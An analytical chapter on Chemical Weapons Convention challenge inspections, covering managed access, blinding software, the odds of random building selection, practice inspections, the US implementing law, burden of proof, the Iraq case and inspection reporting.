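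In October, Koblentz warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. He told Reuters that it had by then paid only 20 percent of its €17 million contribution for 2026. That left €13.6 million outstanding, about two thirds of the sum Dallafior reported missing a month later.

The Director-General must send a team when a valid request arrives, even during a pause in operations, but the Secretariat would have to find the money. In 2002 the OPCW's budget had no separate line for challenge inspections, so Tucker expected any such inspection to take funds from routine ones. The workshop discussed setting up a contingency fund. Part X allows a government considering a request to ask the Director-General first whether the Secretariat could act on it immediately, and with the reserve gone, it would have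 good reason to do so.

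## Managed access

Once on site, inspectors negotiate with the inspected state over which rooms they enter, what they sample and which documents they read. The Convention calls this managed access. It is meant to let inspectors settle the accusation without learning secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. In his chapter of the Thakur and Haru volume, Asada quotes an arms control expert who thought modern equipment could detect traces of chemical agents in reaction vessels even after extensive cleaning. If so, Asada reasons, the important question is whether inspectors can reach the vessels.

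### From "anywhere, anytime" to negotiated access

The United States first proposed something much closer to unlimited access. A presidential directive, *U.S. Initiative to Ban Chemical Weapons*, approved an "anywhere-anytime" inspection regime for facilities that the military or the government owned or controlled. Vice-President George Bush presented the resulting draft treaty in Geneva on 18 April 1984, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. He promised "an entirely new concept" for overcoming the obstacle of verification, according to the record of the Conference on Disarmament, which negotiated the treaty.

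The Soviet state owned nearly all the country's factories, so the American offer, which was limited to government sites, would have opened most of Soviet industry while leaving out private American plants. CBW Events' *USSR and negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an index of documents and press cuttings, lists April 1984 newspaper headlines about Soviet criticism of the draft, which Moscow called a setback.

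The introduction to *Verification*, a study by the Soviet foreign ministry officials Kokeyev and Androsov, describes a "dramatic change" in the Soviet stance on verification after 1985. The change on chemical weapons seems to have come in 1987. The CBW Events index lists a headline from 28 May 1987 about Soviet signals of a shift on inspecting chemical arms sites. By December the Federation of American Scientists was describing a planned treaty that would allow challenge inspections within 48 hours of a request, with no right of refusal.

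In March 1989 Britain proposed a milder kind of inspection, which Asada summarises. Any member could have sent inspectors to a civil or military site in another member state without alleging a breach, but only to check whether anything there was subject to declaration or prohibition. Developing countries thought this too similar to a challenge inspection and did not want more inspectors at their industrial sites. Former negotiators told Asada that part of the idea survived in the routine inspection of certain chemical plants, but a member that wanted to see an undeclared site would still have to make an accusation.

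Once Moscow had accepted inspections without a right of refusal, foreign inspectors might really visit American military sites, which probably helps explain why Washington retreated. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty*, a paper by opponents of the agreement, reports that the Bush administration admitted, apparently in 1991, that letting inspectors go anywhere at any time was unrealistic. A later Heritage Foundation brief calls this a unilateral concession but says it helped speed up the negotiations. The Americans kept the rest of their design. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a report by the U.S. Congress's audit office, still described the draft under negotiation as based on the 1984 proposal.

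The second Heritage paper dates the final draft to September 1991, which must be wrong, because the chairman of the negotiating committee issued another revision, the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), on 10 August 1992. States signed the treaty the following January. The compromise kept the right to inspect any site but not the right to see everything there immediately. Asada describes the five-day timetable and managed access as a balance between effective verification and the protection of business and security secrets.

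### What the inspected state must allow

The rules on access begin at paragraph 38 of Part X, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces. Inside the perimeter, the inspected state negotiates with the inspectors over how much they may see in each place. Paragraph 41 requires the state to allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to two qualifications.

One allowance is for any constitutional obligations the inspected state has regarding property rights or searches and seizures. Asada traces this clause to American insistence. Normally a government cannot use its own constitution to excuse breaking a treaty, as the Permanent Court of International Justice stated in 1932. Paragraph 41 makes an exception to this rule. If an American judge refused a warrant for a private laboratory, the United States could keep the inspectors out of it without breaching the Convention. It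 would still have to accept the inspection and give as much access as it lawfully could.

Some states cannot force an owner to admit inspectors, even when their courts are willing to allow the inspection. Britain, France, Canada, Australia and the United States provide for warrants. Japan instead fines owners who refuse, and Asada notes that this makes it more likely that an inspection will not happen. A company with something to hide might pay the fine rather than let inspectors in.

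Managed access also allows the inspected state, more broadly, to take "such measures as are necessary to protect national security". The paragraph that allows this does not define "national security" or specify who decides what is necessary. An air force, for instance, could invoke this provision to cover a radar without going to court.

Paragraph 41 bars a state from using either allowance to conceal a breach. This rule is hard to apply on the spot because an inspector outside a locked room cannot tell whether it contains a missile guidance system or a nerve agent laboratory, and the officials who know are the ones refusing entry. Asada calls the rule's effectiveness an open question. Another requirement supports the rule by obliging a state that gives less than full access to make every reasonable effort to clear up the concern in some other way.

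Inspectors are also restricted to the methods they need to clarify the stated concern. They may not look for or record clearly unrelated information unless the inspected state asks them to, and they must not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. Wherever possible, they start with the least intrusive procedures and move to more intrusive ones only as necessary. These rules protect the site from a general search, but starting with less intrusive procedures uses up some of the 84 hours. Inspectors who spend a day on interviews and a walk around the buildings before asking for samples may miss the best time to take them.

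Before the inspection team goes in, the inspected state's officials can point out equipment, documents and areas they consider sensitive and unrelated to the accusation. The team must consider their suggestions at every stage. The two sides then negotiate how far the inspectors may go in each place, what they may do there (including sampling), what the inspected state will do itself, and what information it will provide. The state chooses the entry and exit points. The inspectors may ask to see the site from the air, but the state can refuse.

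Part X does not make clear what happens if these negotiations fail. Tucker says the inspected state can use a managed-access technique only if the inspectors agree to it. Paragraph 47 supports this reading because it requires the two sides to negotiate, but paragraph 48 gives the state a "right" to take protective measures. In practice the state decides, because inspectors who think a restriction is unjustified can only argue, propose an alternative and put the refusal in their report.

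Managed access matters less at declared sites that have a facility agreement, a standing arrangement for routine inspections. Inspectors at these sites have unimpeded access within the limits of the agreement and need to negotiate only for access beyond it.

### Covers, computers and samples

Paragraph 48 lists seven protective measures as examples, so a state may propose others. The simplest ones hide things from view. Staff may remove sensitive papers from offices and shroud displays, stores and equipment, including computers and other electronic systems. A cover can hide the instruments on a workbench but leave the workbench's size and shape visible, which may be enough to show that it is not a chemical reactor. This helps less if the suspected item is small.

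Staff may also log off computers and turn off devices that display data. This can stop inspectors from reading a weapon's specifications on a screen, but it can also keep them from seeing production records. Tucker points out that auditing those records can give inspectors new leads. When he wrote, the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing, and the inspected state could limit access to computerised records, so a plant that kept its batch records only on a server would have been hard to audit.

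A more technical measure limits sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the Convention's three schedules and their breakdown products. Inspectors use a gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer, which separates the chemicals in a sample and produces a spectrum for each. Software compares each spectrum with a library of known spectra, and blinding software withholds part of the result. Tucker describes five levels of blinding. At the highest, the chemist learns only whether a Schedule 1 chemical is present, not which one, and cannot check whether the match was exact or partial or whether the machine was working properly.

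A team that chooses the wrong level of blinding cannot easily switch the machine to another level, and would need a second machine for a more detailed analysis. As an alternative to blinding, Tucker suggests that inspectors offer to do all their analyses in front of the inspected state's representatives.

Even at lower levels, the blinding software did not report chemicals outside the schedules. A state could therefore develop a prohibited but unlisted agent that the software would not report. Inspectors who suspected this would have to send samples to an outside laboratory. Mathews reports in the Thakur and Haru volume that the OPCW's scientific advisers recommended adding to its database some unscheduled chemicals that could be used in warfare. This would help identify poisons the OPCW already knew about, but not new ones.

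In exceptional cases, the inspected state may let only individual inspectors into certain parts of the site. Tucker gives the example of a pilot plant, where a company tries out a new process on a small scale. One inspector might walk through to check for prohibited weapons or activities while the rest of the team waits at the door. This exposes the process to one outsider instead of ten, but the other inspectors have to rely on what that person noticed.

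### Choosing buildings at random

The remaining measure is random selective access. The inspected state lets the inspectors choose a certain number or percentage of the buildings and keeps the others closed. It can do the same with the rooms inside a sensitive building.

Suppose a site has 20 similar buildings, two of which contain evidence, and the inspectors may enter five. If they choose blindly, the chance that the first incriminating building is among the 15 they leave out is 15/20. The chance that the second is also left out is then 14/19. Multiplying the two gives about a 55% chance of missing both buildings, so the inspectors have about a 45% chance of entering at least one. If they may enter *n* buildings, the chance is:

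1 − [(20 − *n*) / 20 × (19 − *n*) / 19]

The table shows how the result changes with the number of buildings inspectors enter and the number that contain evidence.

| Buildings entered, out of 20 | Chance of a hit if 1 contains evidence | If 2 do | If 4 do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 15% | 28% | 51% |
| 5 | 25% | 45% | 72% |
| 8 | 40% | 65% | 90% |
| 10 | 50% | 76% | 96% |
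| 15 | 75% | 95% | over 99% |

If two buildings are incriminating, the inspectors need to enter six buildings to have a better than even chance of entering at least one of them, and 14 to raise that chance above 90%. Each extra building takes time and adds less to the chance than the one before. At some point the state might as well open the whole site.

The method is much better at finding a large stockpile than a single laboratory. If a government has spread its shells over four of the bunkers and the inspectors choose five to enter, they have a 72% chance of entering at least one that holds shells. If all the shells are in one bunker, the chance falls to 25%. The government therefore has a reason to concentrate the evidence, and it may have several days to do so before the inspectors get in.

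Inspectors may enter the right building and still miss the evidence. If they have a 60% chance of noticing it in each incriminating building they enter, the overall chance of detection with five choices and two such buildings falls from 45% to about 28%. The 60% is illustrative, and the real figure would depend on what the state was hiding and how well it had cleaned up.

Inspectors can improve the odds by not choosing at random, since Part X gives them access to buildings "of their choice". If a walk around the site allowed them to rule out ten buildings as canteens and offices, and both incriminating buildings were among the other ten, five choices would give them a 78% chance of entering at least one. A tip from the requesting state could raise that chance further.

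The fictional case at the 2002 workshop showed how a government could misuse random selection. Officials offered the inspectors five of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory, chosen at random by room number. If one room contained evidence, the inspectors had a 33% chance of entering it. The five rooms were empty and dimly lit. On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area and asked to see it. The officials refused because it was not among the rooms drawn.

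Tucker reports that some participants thought this was an inappropriate use of random selection. The method works best when buildings look the same and serve the same purpose, as storage bunkers do, because seeing a few reveals something about the others, but the rooms of a laboratory can have entirely different uses. Several experts thought the inspectors should have been allowed to walk through the building with all the doors open before choosing five rooms. That would have exposed more to view, but random selection gives a secret laboratory the same protection as a legitimate one.

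### What practice inspections found

British officials began holding trial challenge inspections at government facilities in the late 1980s, before negotiators had finished the treaty. Some participants acted as inspectors and others as hosts. A main aim was to work out how to protect national security and sensitive intelligence information. John Walker of the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office presented the lessons at a 2002 workshop.

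The most important finding from the exercises was that the hosts could give some form of access to every building, however sensitive, if they prepared the site carefully. This is evidence that no building has to be completely closed to inspectors. However, the government was assessing its own exercises, and "some form of access" could mean only a look through the door.

The British trials also showed how much an inspection depends on behaviour. Hosts did better when they admitted not knowing an answer and went to find it than when they guessed. Being open where they had nothing to protect earned them credibility that was useful elsewhere on the site. But inspectors suspected they were being led when hosts seemed too helpful. Walker advised inspectors to look for anomalies, follow paper trails and seek evidence for whatever the hosts told them, without letting the use of equipment dominate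 the inspection.

In one trial inspection, the person playing the requesting state's observer had instructions to collect intelligence and tried hard to do so. The hosts confined the observer to a small room for the whole inspection. This protected their secrets, but they looked guilty when the observer called a press conference and accused them of concealing essential information.

Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States also held trials, some with OPCW representatives. In Brazil, some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75% of what they heard. That is a serious problem when the inspection depends on spotting small inconsistencies. At American military sites, the hosts tended to make their opening briefings as uninformative as possible. Tucker ranks these among the worst briefings in any inspection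 or exercise, and chemical companies' briefings during routine inspections among the best.

All these trials used teams of about ten people, but a large military base or chemical complex could need many more. The OPCW's 2025 exercise in Slovakia was also small, with 13 inspectors. The lessons in Tucker's volume do not include how often inspectors found or missed a planted violation. The trials are good evidence that hosts and inspectors can agree on access to sensitive places, but they do not show how often managed access would let a violator escape detection.

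The 2002 workshop used a fictional case to examine the problem of inspecting a large site. The case, written by an official of the U.S. Department of Defense, involved 30 inspectors and a chemical complex with about 50 structures. The hosts sent all the workers home except one manager. They said this would give the inspectors greater access, but it also removed the people the inspectors would have wanted to question. The inspectors also had to wait to enter several buildings because the keys were hard to find. When they asked to sample what looked like drums of chemical waste, the hosts instead offered them waste water from the treatment plant, on condition that they used blinding software.

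By the end of the 84 hours, the inspectors had received at least partial access to every structure. They had analysed a few samples and detected no Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals, but some ambiguities remained. This result was scripted, so it is not evidence of the odds of success in a real inspection, but it shows how a government could meet the demand for access to every building and still leave the accusation unresolved.

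Tucker concludes that people often wrongly present managed access as a cure-all for the conflict between verification and secrecy. He argues that it offers inspectors few if any benefits and that they become suspicious when a state asks for too much of it. This seems a little too harsh, since the American retreat suggests that governments would probably not have agreed to open undeclared military sites without some protection for their secrets. But once inspectors arrive, nearly every measure on the list makes their work harder.

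### The American implementing law

The U.S. Senate approved the Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997). The following year Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which permits stronger restrictions on inspections than the shrouds and closed rooms allowed under Part X. Section 307 allows the President to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests.

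The objection to the American legislation, which allows a President to refuse a challenge inspection, is that the Convention gives no state a right to do so. Iran raised the legislation at the 2003 review conference, when it answered U.S. accusations by charging the United States with violating the treaty. Asada agrees that the United States would be in breach if a President used the power. He also sets out the defence that passing the law was not itself a breach, because the United States' promise to let inspectors in did not include a promise to refrain from such legislation.

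The right to protect national security in paragraph 41 looks like a weak legal basis for an actual refusal. The paragraph allows protective measures "under managed access", which presupposes that inspectors have some access, and it places them alongside a duty to allow as much access as possible. The constitutional allowance does not help much either, because it concerns property rights and searches, whereas section 307 concerns national security. The British trials also weaken the practical case for refusal, because if hosts can arrange some access to even the most sensitive building, a President would rarely need to turn inspectors away.

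Asada's defence therefore seems right within its limits, but any other member could use it. A government with a secret weapons programme could pass an identical law and remain within the treaty until inspectors asked to come.

The Act also forbids sending samples collected during an inspection in the United States to a laboratory abroad for analysis. This could protect a company's formulas, and the United States can point out that Part X makes sampling a matter for negotiation. But inspectors sometimes need an outside laboratory because they took a sample too late to analyse it on site or suspect a chemical that their software does not report. In the workshop's fictional case, the Director-General told the team to bring duplicates of any suspicious or ambiguous samples back to headquarters for confirmation. The Act would prohibit that analysis if the samples came from an inspection in the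 United States.

An American laboratory could analyze the samples, but the other member states would then depend on a laboratory in the country under suspicion. Tucker notes that inspectors would not trust results from a facility's own equipment unless they kept full control of the analysis. They would probably want the same control in an American laboratory. The ban on exporting samples is likely to cause a dispute sooner than section 307, because the ban applies automatically when inspectors want to take a sample out of the country, while section 307 requires a President to decide to refuse an inspection.

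## The inspected state's duty to demonstrate compliance

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state that keeps inspectors out of a room to still make "every reasonable effort" to demonstrate its compliance. The more it closes off, the more it has to offer in exchange. This duty partly substitutes for unlimited access, so it matters a great deal what the duty requires and what happens if an honest effort does not settle whether the state is complying.

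### Where the duty appears

The inspected state's general duty comes from paragraph 11(a) of Article IX, which gives it "the right and the obligation" to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance and, for that purpose, to enable the inspectors to fulfil their mandate (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*).

In context, the duty to demonstrate "compliance with this Convention" is much narrower than the phrase alone, which could extend to every chemical plant in the country. The mandate puts the inspection request into instructions for the team, and paragraph 11(b) allows access only to establish facts relevant to the stated concern. If the request alleges that soldiers are filling gas shells at one depot, the state has to address the depot and the shells.

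Paragraph 20 also requires the state to assist the inspectors throughout. If the state proposes something other than "full and comprehensive access", it must make every reasonable effort to agree with them on how to establish the facts. The U.S. government infers that a state will normally demonstrate its compliance by giving full access, and that a state which closes part of the site must seek agreement on the best alternative.

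Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex applies the same standard to particular situations.

| Provision | When it applies | What the state must make every reasonable effort to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article IX, paragraph 11(a) | In every challenge inspection | Demonstrate its compliance and enable the inspectors to fulfil their mandate |
| Article IX, paragraph 20 | The state proposes an alternative to full access | Agree with the inspectors on how to establish the facts |
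| Part X, paragraph 29 | The state does not fully open a vehicle that is leaving and is subject to inspection | Show that the vehicle has no connection with the suspected breach |
| Part X, paragraph 42 | The state gives less than full access to places, activities or information | Provide other means of clarifying the concern |
| Part X, paragraph 49 | The state covers or closes an object, building, structure, container or vehicle | Show that this particular item has no connection with the suspected breach |
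| Part X, paragraph 52 | The state limits access to unrelated areas of a declared weapons laboratory or test site | Show that those areas have no connection with the suspected breach |

Paragraphs 42 and 49 overlap, but they deal with different refusals. Suppose officials cover a machine and decline to say how much the plant produced last year. Paragraph 49 requires them to show that the machine has nothing to do with the suspected violation. Paragraph 42 applies to the missing production figure and requires them to give the inspectors another way to work out what the plant has been making.

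Paragraph 50 gives examples of how a state can satisfy paragraph 49. The state can lift part of a cover, let inspectors look into a room from the entrance, or use "other methods". It decides how much of the cover to lift.

Paragraph 29 gives inspectors a right to inspect "vehicular traffic", a term that American negotiators insisted on because they did not want inspectors to have a right to examine each vehicle. Paragraph 52 is stricter by implication, because it mentions only the areas of a weapons laboratory that are unrelated to chemical weapons. The U.S. government takes this to mean that a state would normally give inspectors full access to the related areas.

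According to the U.S. government, paragraph 13 of the Convention's Confidentiality Annex lets states take whatever measures they consider necessary to protect confidentiality, provided they fulfil their obligations to demonstrate compliance.

### A right as well as an obligation

A right to demonstrate compliance seems odd when the inspected state already has a duty to do so. According to the U.S. government, the negotiators made the right explicit to reassure some developing countries that feared abuse of challenge inspections.

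The right to demonstrate compliance matters most to a state that wants to clear its name. Suppose a rival alleges that a pesticide factory is making nerve agent, and the inspectors want only to sample the tanks. Because the state has a right as well as an obligation, it can press them to look at sales ledgers and customers' delivery notes, where an obligation alone might only require it to answer their questions. Part X supports this by letting inspectors record information that seems unrelated if the state expressly asks them to. A state can also act before anyone requests an inspection. As Trapp notes, it may ask the Executive Council to help clarify its own compliance.

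Because it has a duty to demonstrate compliance, the inspected state cannot stay silent and wait for others to prove the case against it, as a criminal defendant can in many countries. Bertha (2021) stresses in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the state must cooperate with the inspectors.

### What "every reasonable effort" requires

Lawyers distinguish between promising a result, such as finishing a house by June, and promising conduct, such as treating a patient carefully. The inspected state has promised conduct. Like a doctor whose patient does not recover, it can keep its promise even if its efforts do not demonstrate compliance. In its comment on paragraph 49, the U.S. government calls the duty "not an absolute requirement to demonstrate compliance".

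The Convention does not define "every reasonable effort". "Every" means that one decent attempt is not enough if the state could reasonably make another. "Reasonable" limits this duty, so a state does not have to disclose, for example, a missile's design to disprove a rumour about a storeroom.

Asada, in the Thakur and Haru volume, concludes that a state which shows that it took "all necessary measures" to get inspectors into a military base in a country outside the Convention would not be in breach, even if none ever entered. Part X contains no similar clause requiring a state to prove that it made every reasonable effort on its own territory, but the same principle applies. The state is responsible for what it did, and bad luck or missing evidence does not by itself put it in breach.

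An inspected state must do more to demonstrate compliance when it gives inspectors less access. The U.S. government describes paragraph 42 as a counterweight to the state's right to protect itself, and thinks that any restriction on access creates an additional obligation to offer other evidence. It also points out that a state needs a legitimate reason to invoke national security but does not have to disclose it. This makes paragraph 42 especially important, because inspectors can judge the other evidence even though they cannot check the reason for restricting access.

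Challenge inspectors depend on the inspected state's cooperation more than routine inspectors do. The general rules in Part II of the Verification Annex give inspectors rights to interview staff, examine documents, take photographs and collect samples. According to the U.S. government, an obligation to negotiate replaces these rights inside the perimeter during a challenge inspection. An official who refuses an interview may therefore be acting within the rules. But if officials refuse interviews, documents and samples one after another, the state has to explain how else it can demonstrate compliance.

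A legal obstacle does not end the inspected state's duty to demonstrate compliance. Paragraph 42 makes no exception when a constitution restricts access. If a court refused a warrant for a private building, the state would still have to look for evidence outside the building.

The Convention does not list what counts as failing to demonstrate compliance, but some cases are clear. A state fails if it locks a building and offers no alternative to access, or if it shreds production records after the notice arrives. Offering only evidence unrelated to the accusation is hardly better. A state does not fail merely by rejecting a method that would expose a secret, if it offers another way to answer the same question.

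For harder cases, a sensible test is whether the state could have taken a further step that would have helped settle the concern without exposing an unrelated secret. If it had time to take such a step but refused, it did not make every reasonable effort. The U.S. government reasons similarly about traffic leaving a site. A state may keep the traffic log itself, but letting inspectors keep it strengthens the state's case that it has met the duty.

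A state that has no chemical weapons can still violate Article IX. If its government refuses to cooperate with inspectors, even out of pride or habit, it breaches its duty to demonstrate compliance. The inspectors' report must describe how far the state cooperated, so the other member states would learn of the refusal.

### Who carries the burden of proof

The Convention's wording gives some support to the view that an accused state must prove its innocence. The state has to "demonstrate its compliance", and under paragraph 49 it has to show that a covered object is not connected with a breach. No one has to prove the accusation first, and the requesting state may withhold its intelligence. This seems to reverse the rule in a criminal trial, where the prosecutor must prove the case and the defendant may stay silent.

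On the other reading, the Convention shifts only the burden of production. The state has to bring evidence because it controls the site, staff and records, and can usually produce that evidence far more easily than a foreign inspector could find it. But the text contains no presumption of guilt if the evidence is inconclusive. No clause treats an unexplained drum as a chemical weapon or an unresolved concern as a breach.

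Several provisions fit this second reading better. Under Part X, inspectors are to gather "sufficient relevant facts to clarify the concern", so they have to investigate for themselves as well as assess the state's defence. Under Article IX, the Executive Council must then address "whether any non-compliance has occurred". If the state carried the burden of persuasion, the Council would more naturally ask whether the state had demonstrated its compliance. "Every reasonable effort" would also be a strange standard for a burden of persuasion, because a party with that burden loses an undecided case no matter how hard it tried.

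Legal commentary on fact-finding supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Thilo Marauhn, in the commentary on the Convention edited by Krutzsch, Myjer and Trapp, treats fact-finding as the first and decisive step and leaves the political and legal assessment to the OPCW's political bodies. As Trapp summarises him, the inspectors and the Director-General must relate their findings to the specific concern but need not predetermine the Council's decision. Marauhn's account is not a theory of the burden of proof, but if an inconclusive report automatically counted against the inspected state, the inspectors would decide the case simply by failing to clear that state.

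The negotiators also never fully agreed on who would decide whether the inspected state had met its burden of persuasion. According to the U.S. government, some developing countries wanted an international body to rule on compliance, while the United States and others did not. The compromise was that the Council would "address" concerns. In the American view, this does not include deciding whether a breach occurred, but Trapp thinks the Council can decide this.

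If the American view is right, there is no common verdict, and the Convention assigns the burden of persuasion to no one. Each government can apply its own standard of proof, so one may treat an unanswered question as proof of guilt while another gives the inspected state the benefit of the doubt.

If Trapp is right, the voting rule partly serves as a burden of persuasion. The Council normally needs 28 of its 41 votes to act, so if its members are undecided, it does nothing and the accused state benefits. This protection is incomplete because "doubts or concerns" alone are enough for the Council to ask a state to correct a situation by a deadline, and the U.S. government understands a concern to be an issue that is still unresolved or ambiguous. If the state ignores the deadline, the Conference can suspend some of the state's rights on the Council's recommendation. Governments could therefore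 penalize a state for failing to remove a doubt, but only if enough of them chose to.

The reading that moves only the burden of production is stronger. It still allows the Council to take obstruction into account. If a state refuses to show evidence that it controls and could safely reveal, other governments can reasonably suspect that the evidence would hurt its case. A gap that remains after the state has shown everything it could is much weaker grounds for suspicion.

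### A locked laboratory

Suppose a request alleges that scientists at an undeclared army research centre are making small batches of nerve agent. One laboratory is locked, and the army says it houses work on a coating that hides aircraft from radar. Officials will not let the inspectors walk around inside, but they could offer a view from the doorway, a partly uncovered machine, a yes-or-no chemical test and some records.

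From the doorway, inspectors can see whether the room contains a production line, large reaction vessels or racks of shells. They can also compare its size with the building plan and ask about any space that seems to be missing. But they cannot identify the liquid in a flask, and a chemist working on a coating may need much the same glassware and fume hoods as one making a nerve agent. They also see the room only as it looks that day, perhaps five days after the army received notice.

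Suppose a cover hides something about the size of a refrigerator. If the army lifts one corner and reveals a rack of electronics, the inspectors can rule out a chemical reactor in that part of the object. They learn little about the rest, because the army chose the corner. They would learn more if they chose it themselves. Paragraph 50 leaves that choice to the army, but an army hiding only electronics might well let the inspectors choose.

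For the chemical test, an inspector could wipe the workbench, the fume hood and the drain. Blinding software would limit the result to a yes or no and keep the army's formula secret. A negative result makes a listed nerve agent less likely, but the scientists could have worked with an unlisted agent or at a bench that nobody wiped. Mathews, in the Thakur and Haru volume, also asks how the inspectors' equipment could verify the absence of *any* Schedule 1 chemical.

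Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say that inspectors initially see a 20% chance that the laboratory has made a nerve agent. The test would detect traces of a listed agent 80% of the time and never gives a false alarm. If every agent under suspicion is on the list, a negative result reduces the chance to:

(0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80) ≈ 5%

If half of the initial suspicion concerns an unlisted agent that the test cannot report, that half survives the test untouched:

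(0.10 × 0.20 + 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.80) ≈ 13%

The same test therefore nearly settles one accusation but does little to resolve another. Naming a particular agent in the request would help the inspectors, and an honest state, choose the right test.

A positive result would not be conclusive either because, as Bertha explains, the Convention allows the use of Schedule 1 chemicals for research and for testing defences against chemical weapons. The inspectors would then have to ask how much of the chemical the laboratory had, what it was for and whether the state should have declared it.

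Inspectors would mostly have to answer those questions from the records. Purchase orders, waste receipts and laboratory notebooks can cover months or years, so they may reveal work that stopped before the inspectors arrived. The army could black out the recipe for the coating and leave the orders for nerve agent ingredients visible. But its staff could forge the notebooks or buy the ingredients without recording the purchase. The records would be more useful if inspectors could compare them with a supplier's invoices. The supplier is outside the perimeter, where inspectors have no right of access, so the army would have to obtain the invoices for them.

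An army that allowed inspectors only to look in from the doorway would struggle to claim that it had made every reasonable effort. Secrecy would be a poor reason to refuse the blinded test, which would reveal almost nothing about a radar coating. An army that made all four offers would have a much better claim. Even then, someone might have made a few grams of an unlisted poison in the room and cleaned up carefully, so the state would have met its duty without proving its innocence. Bertha warns that a team may be unable to draw clear conclusions because of this lack of evidence.

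### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

The UN Security Council imposed a much heavier duty on Iraq, which was not a member of the Convention, after the 1991 Gulf War. Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and to accept their destruction under international supervision. The ban on buying Iraqi oil would remain until the Security Council agreed that Iraq had done what the resolution required, and any permanent member could veto that decision. The sanctions therefore stayed in place as long as there was doubt, so Iraq carried the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production.

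In November 2002 Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and 30 days to make a complete declaration. On 27 January 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical and biological inspectors, told the Security Council that an Iraqi air force document indicated that Iraq had dropped 6,500 fewer chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988 than it had declared. Blix treated the roughly 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent that those bombs would have held as unaccounted for. He also reported that Iraq had no convincing evidence that it had destroyed its anthrax, and that he had information conflicting with its account of the nerve agent VX.

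On 14 February, Blix returned to the 1,000 tonnes and warned the Security Council that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", though he did not exclude the possibility. The American and British governments maintained that Iraq did have banned weapons, and they invaded in March.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, judged in its main report in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no credible indication that Iraq had resumed production. The Group had found only a small number of old chemical munitions, but C. J. Chivers reported in *The New York Times* in 2014 that American troops had found roughly 5,000 between 2004 and 2011, all made before 1991. Iraq's accounts had real gaps, but the active weapons programme that many people had inferred from them did not exist.

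Iraq had not proved its central claim, that it no longer had a chemical arsenal, but the claim was largely true. A bomb can be unaccounted for because someone hid it, but also because a clerk miscounted or a crew destroyed it without keeping a record. Conversely, as Asada points out, failing to detect a violation does not prove there was none, although the public may well think it does.

An obvious reply is that Iraq brought the doubt on itself. It destroyed many of its weapons in secret, although the Security Council had required supervision, and then could not document the destruction. Until 1995 it denied having had a biological weapons programme. Asada recalls that in 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency discovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in a complex that also contained facilities the agency had been inspecting. When a UN inspector found the air force document in 1998,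 Iraqi officials took it from her. The Survey Group also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons. Given this record, inspectors would have been negligent to take Iraq at its word.

This reply explains why the suspicion was justified and largely Iraq's fault, but it does not show that the missing bombs existed. Under the Convention, a member that secretly destroyed evidence during a challenge inspection would have failed to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance, and other members could hold it responsible for that breach without claiming to know that it had chemical weapons. Under Resolution 687, by contrast, either missing paperwork or a hidden arsenal could keep the sanctions in force. That may be a defensible way to put pressure on a government with Iraq's record, but it is a poor way to find out whether the government has banned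 weapons.

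## The inspection report and the Council's judgment

After a challenge inspection, the inspectors report the facts and the Executive Council decides what to do about them. On Trapp's reading, the Council can find that the inspected state broke the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that would take 28 of its 41 votes. No challenge inspection was on record by July 2025, so the closest evidence of how the Council would judge one comes from votes on Syria and Russia.

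### Three reports in 30 days

When the inspection ends, the team must leave the country as quickly as possible. It must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its normal place of work, and the Director-General passes the report to the requesting state, the inspected state and the Council. The requesting state may already know much of what the report contains, because the inspectors must keep its observer informed of their findings, and the observer may contact that state's embassy throughout the inspection.

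The inspected state must receive a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection. It can identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons that it does not want the Technical Secretariat to circulate. The Secretariat must consider the changes the state proposes and adopt them "wherever possible", at its own discretion. The requesting state has no right to comment on the draft. The inspected state could try to use this stage to soften the findings, but the requesting state already has the preliminary report and could ask about any large difference between it and the final version.

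Under the full treaty text published by the OPCW, the final report is due within 30 days of the end of the inspection. The copy of Part X on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site omits several words from the sentence setting this deadline, so the 30 days appear to start later. In the slowest case under the normal timetable, the inspectors finish eight and a half days after the inspected state receives notice, and the final report would be due about five and a half weeks after that notice.

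### Facts without a verdict

The final report contains the inspectors' factual findings and their assessment of how much access and cooperation they received. The inspectors must also explain how far this allowed them to carry out their mandate. If the inspected state refused to accept the observer, the report records that too.

The inspectors report what they find but do not rule on whether the state broke the Convention. Trapp describes fact-finding as translating a legal and political question into a series of technical ones. A team could report, for example, that a wipe sample from a drain contained a breakdown product of sarin, that the plant manager could not explain it, and that officials withheld the purchase records. Governments would then decide whether this amounted to making a chemical weapon.

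The assessment of access matters most when the inspectors find nothing. A clean result is much stronger evidence of compliance if they walked through every building than if they saw only five of 15 rooms.

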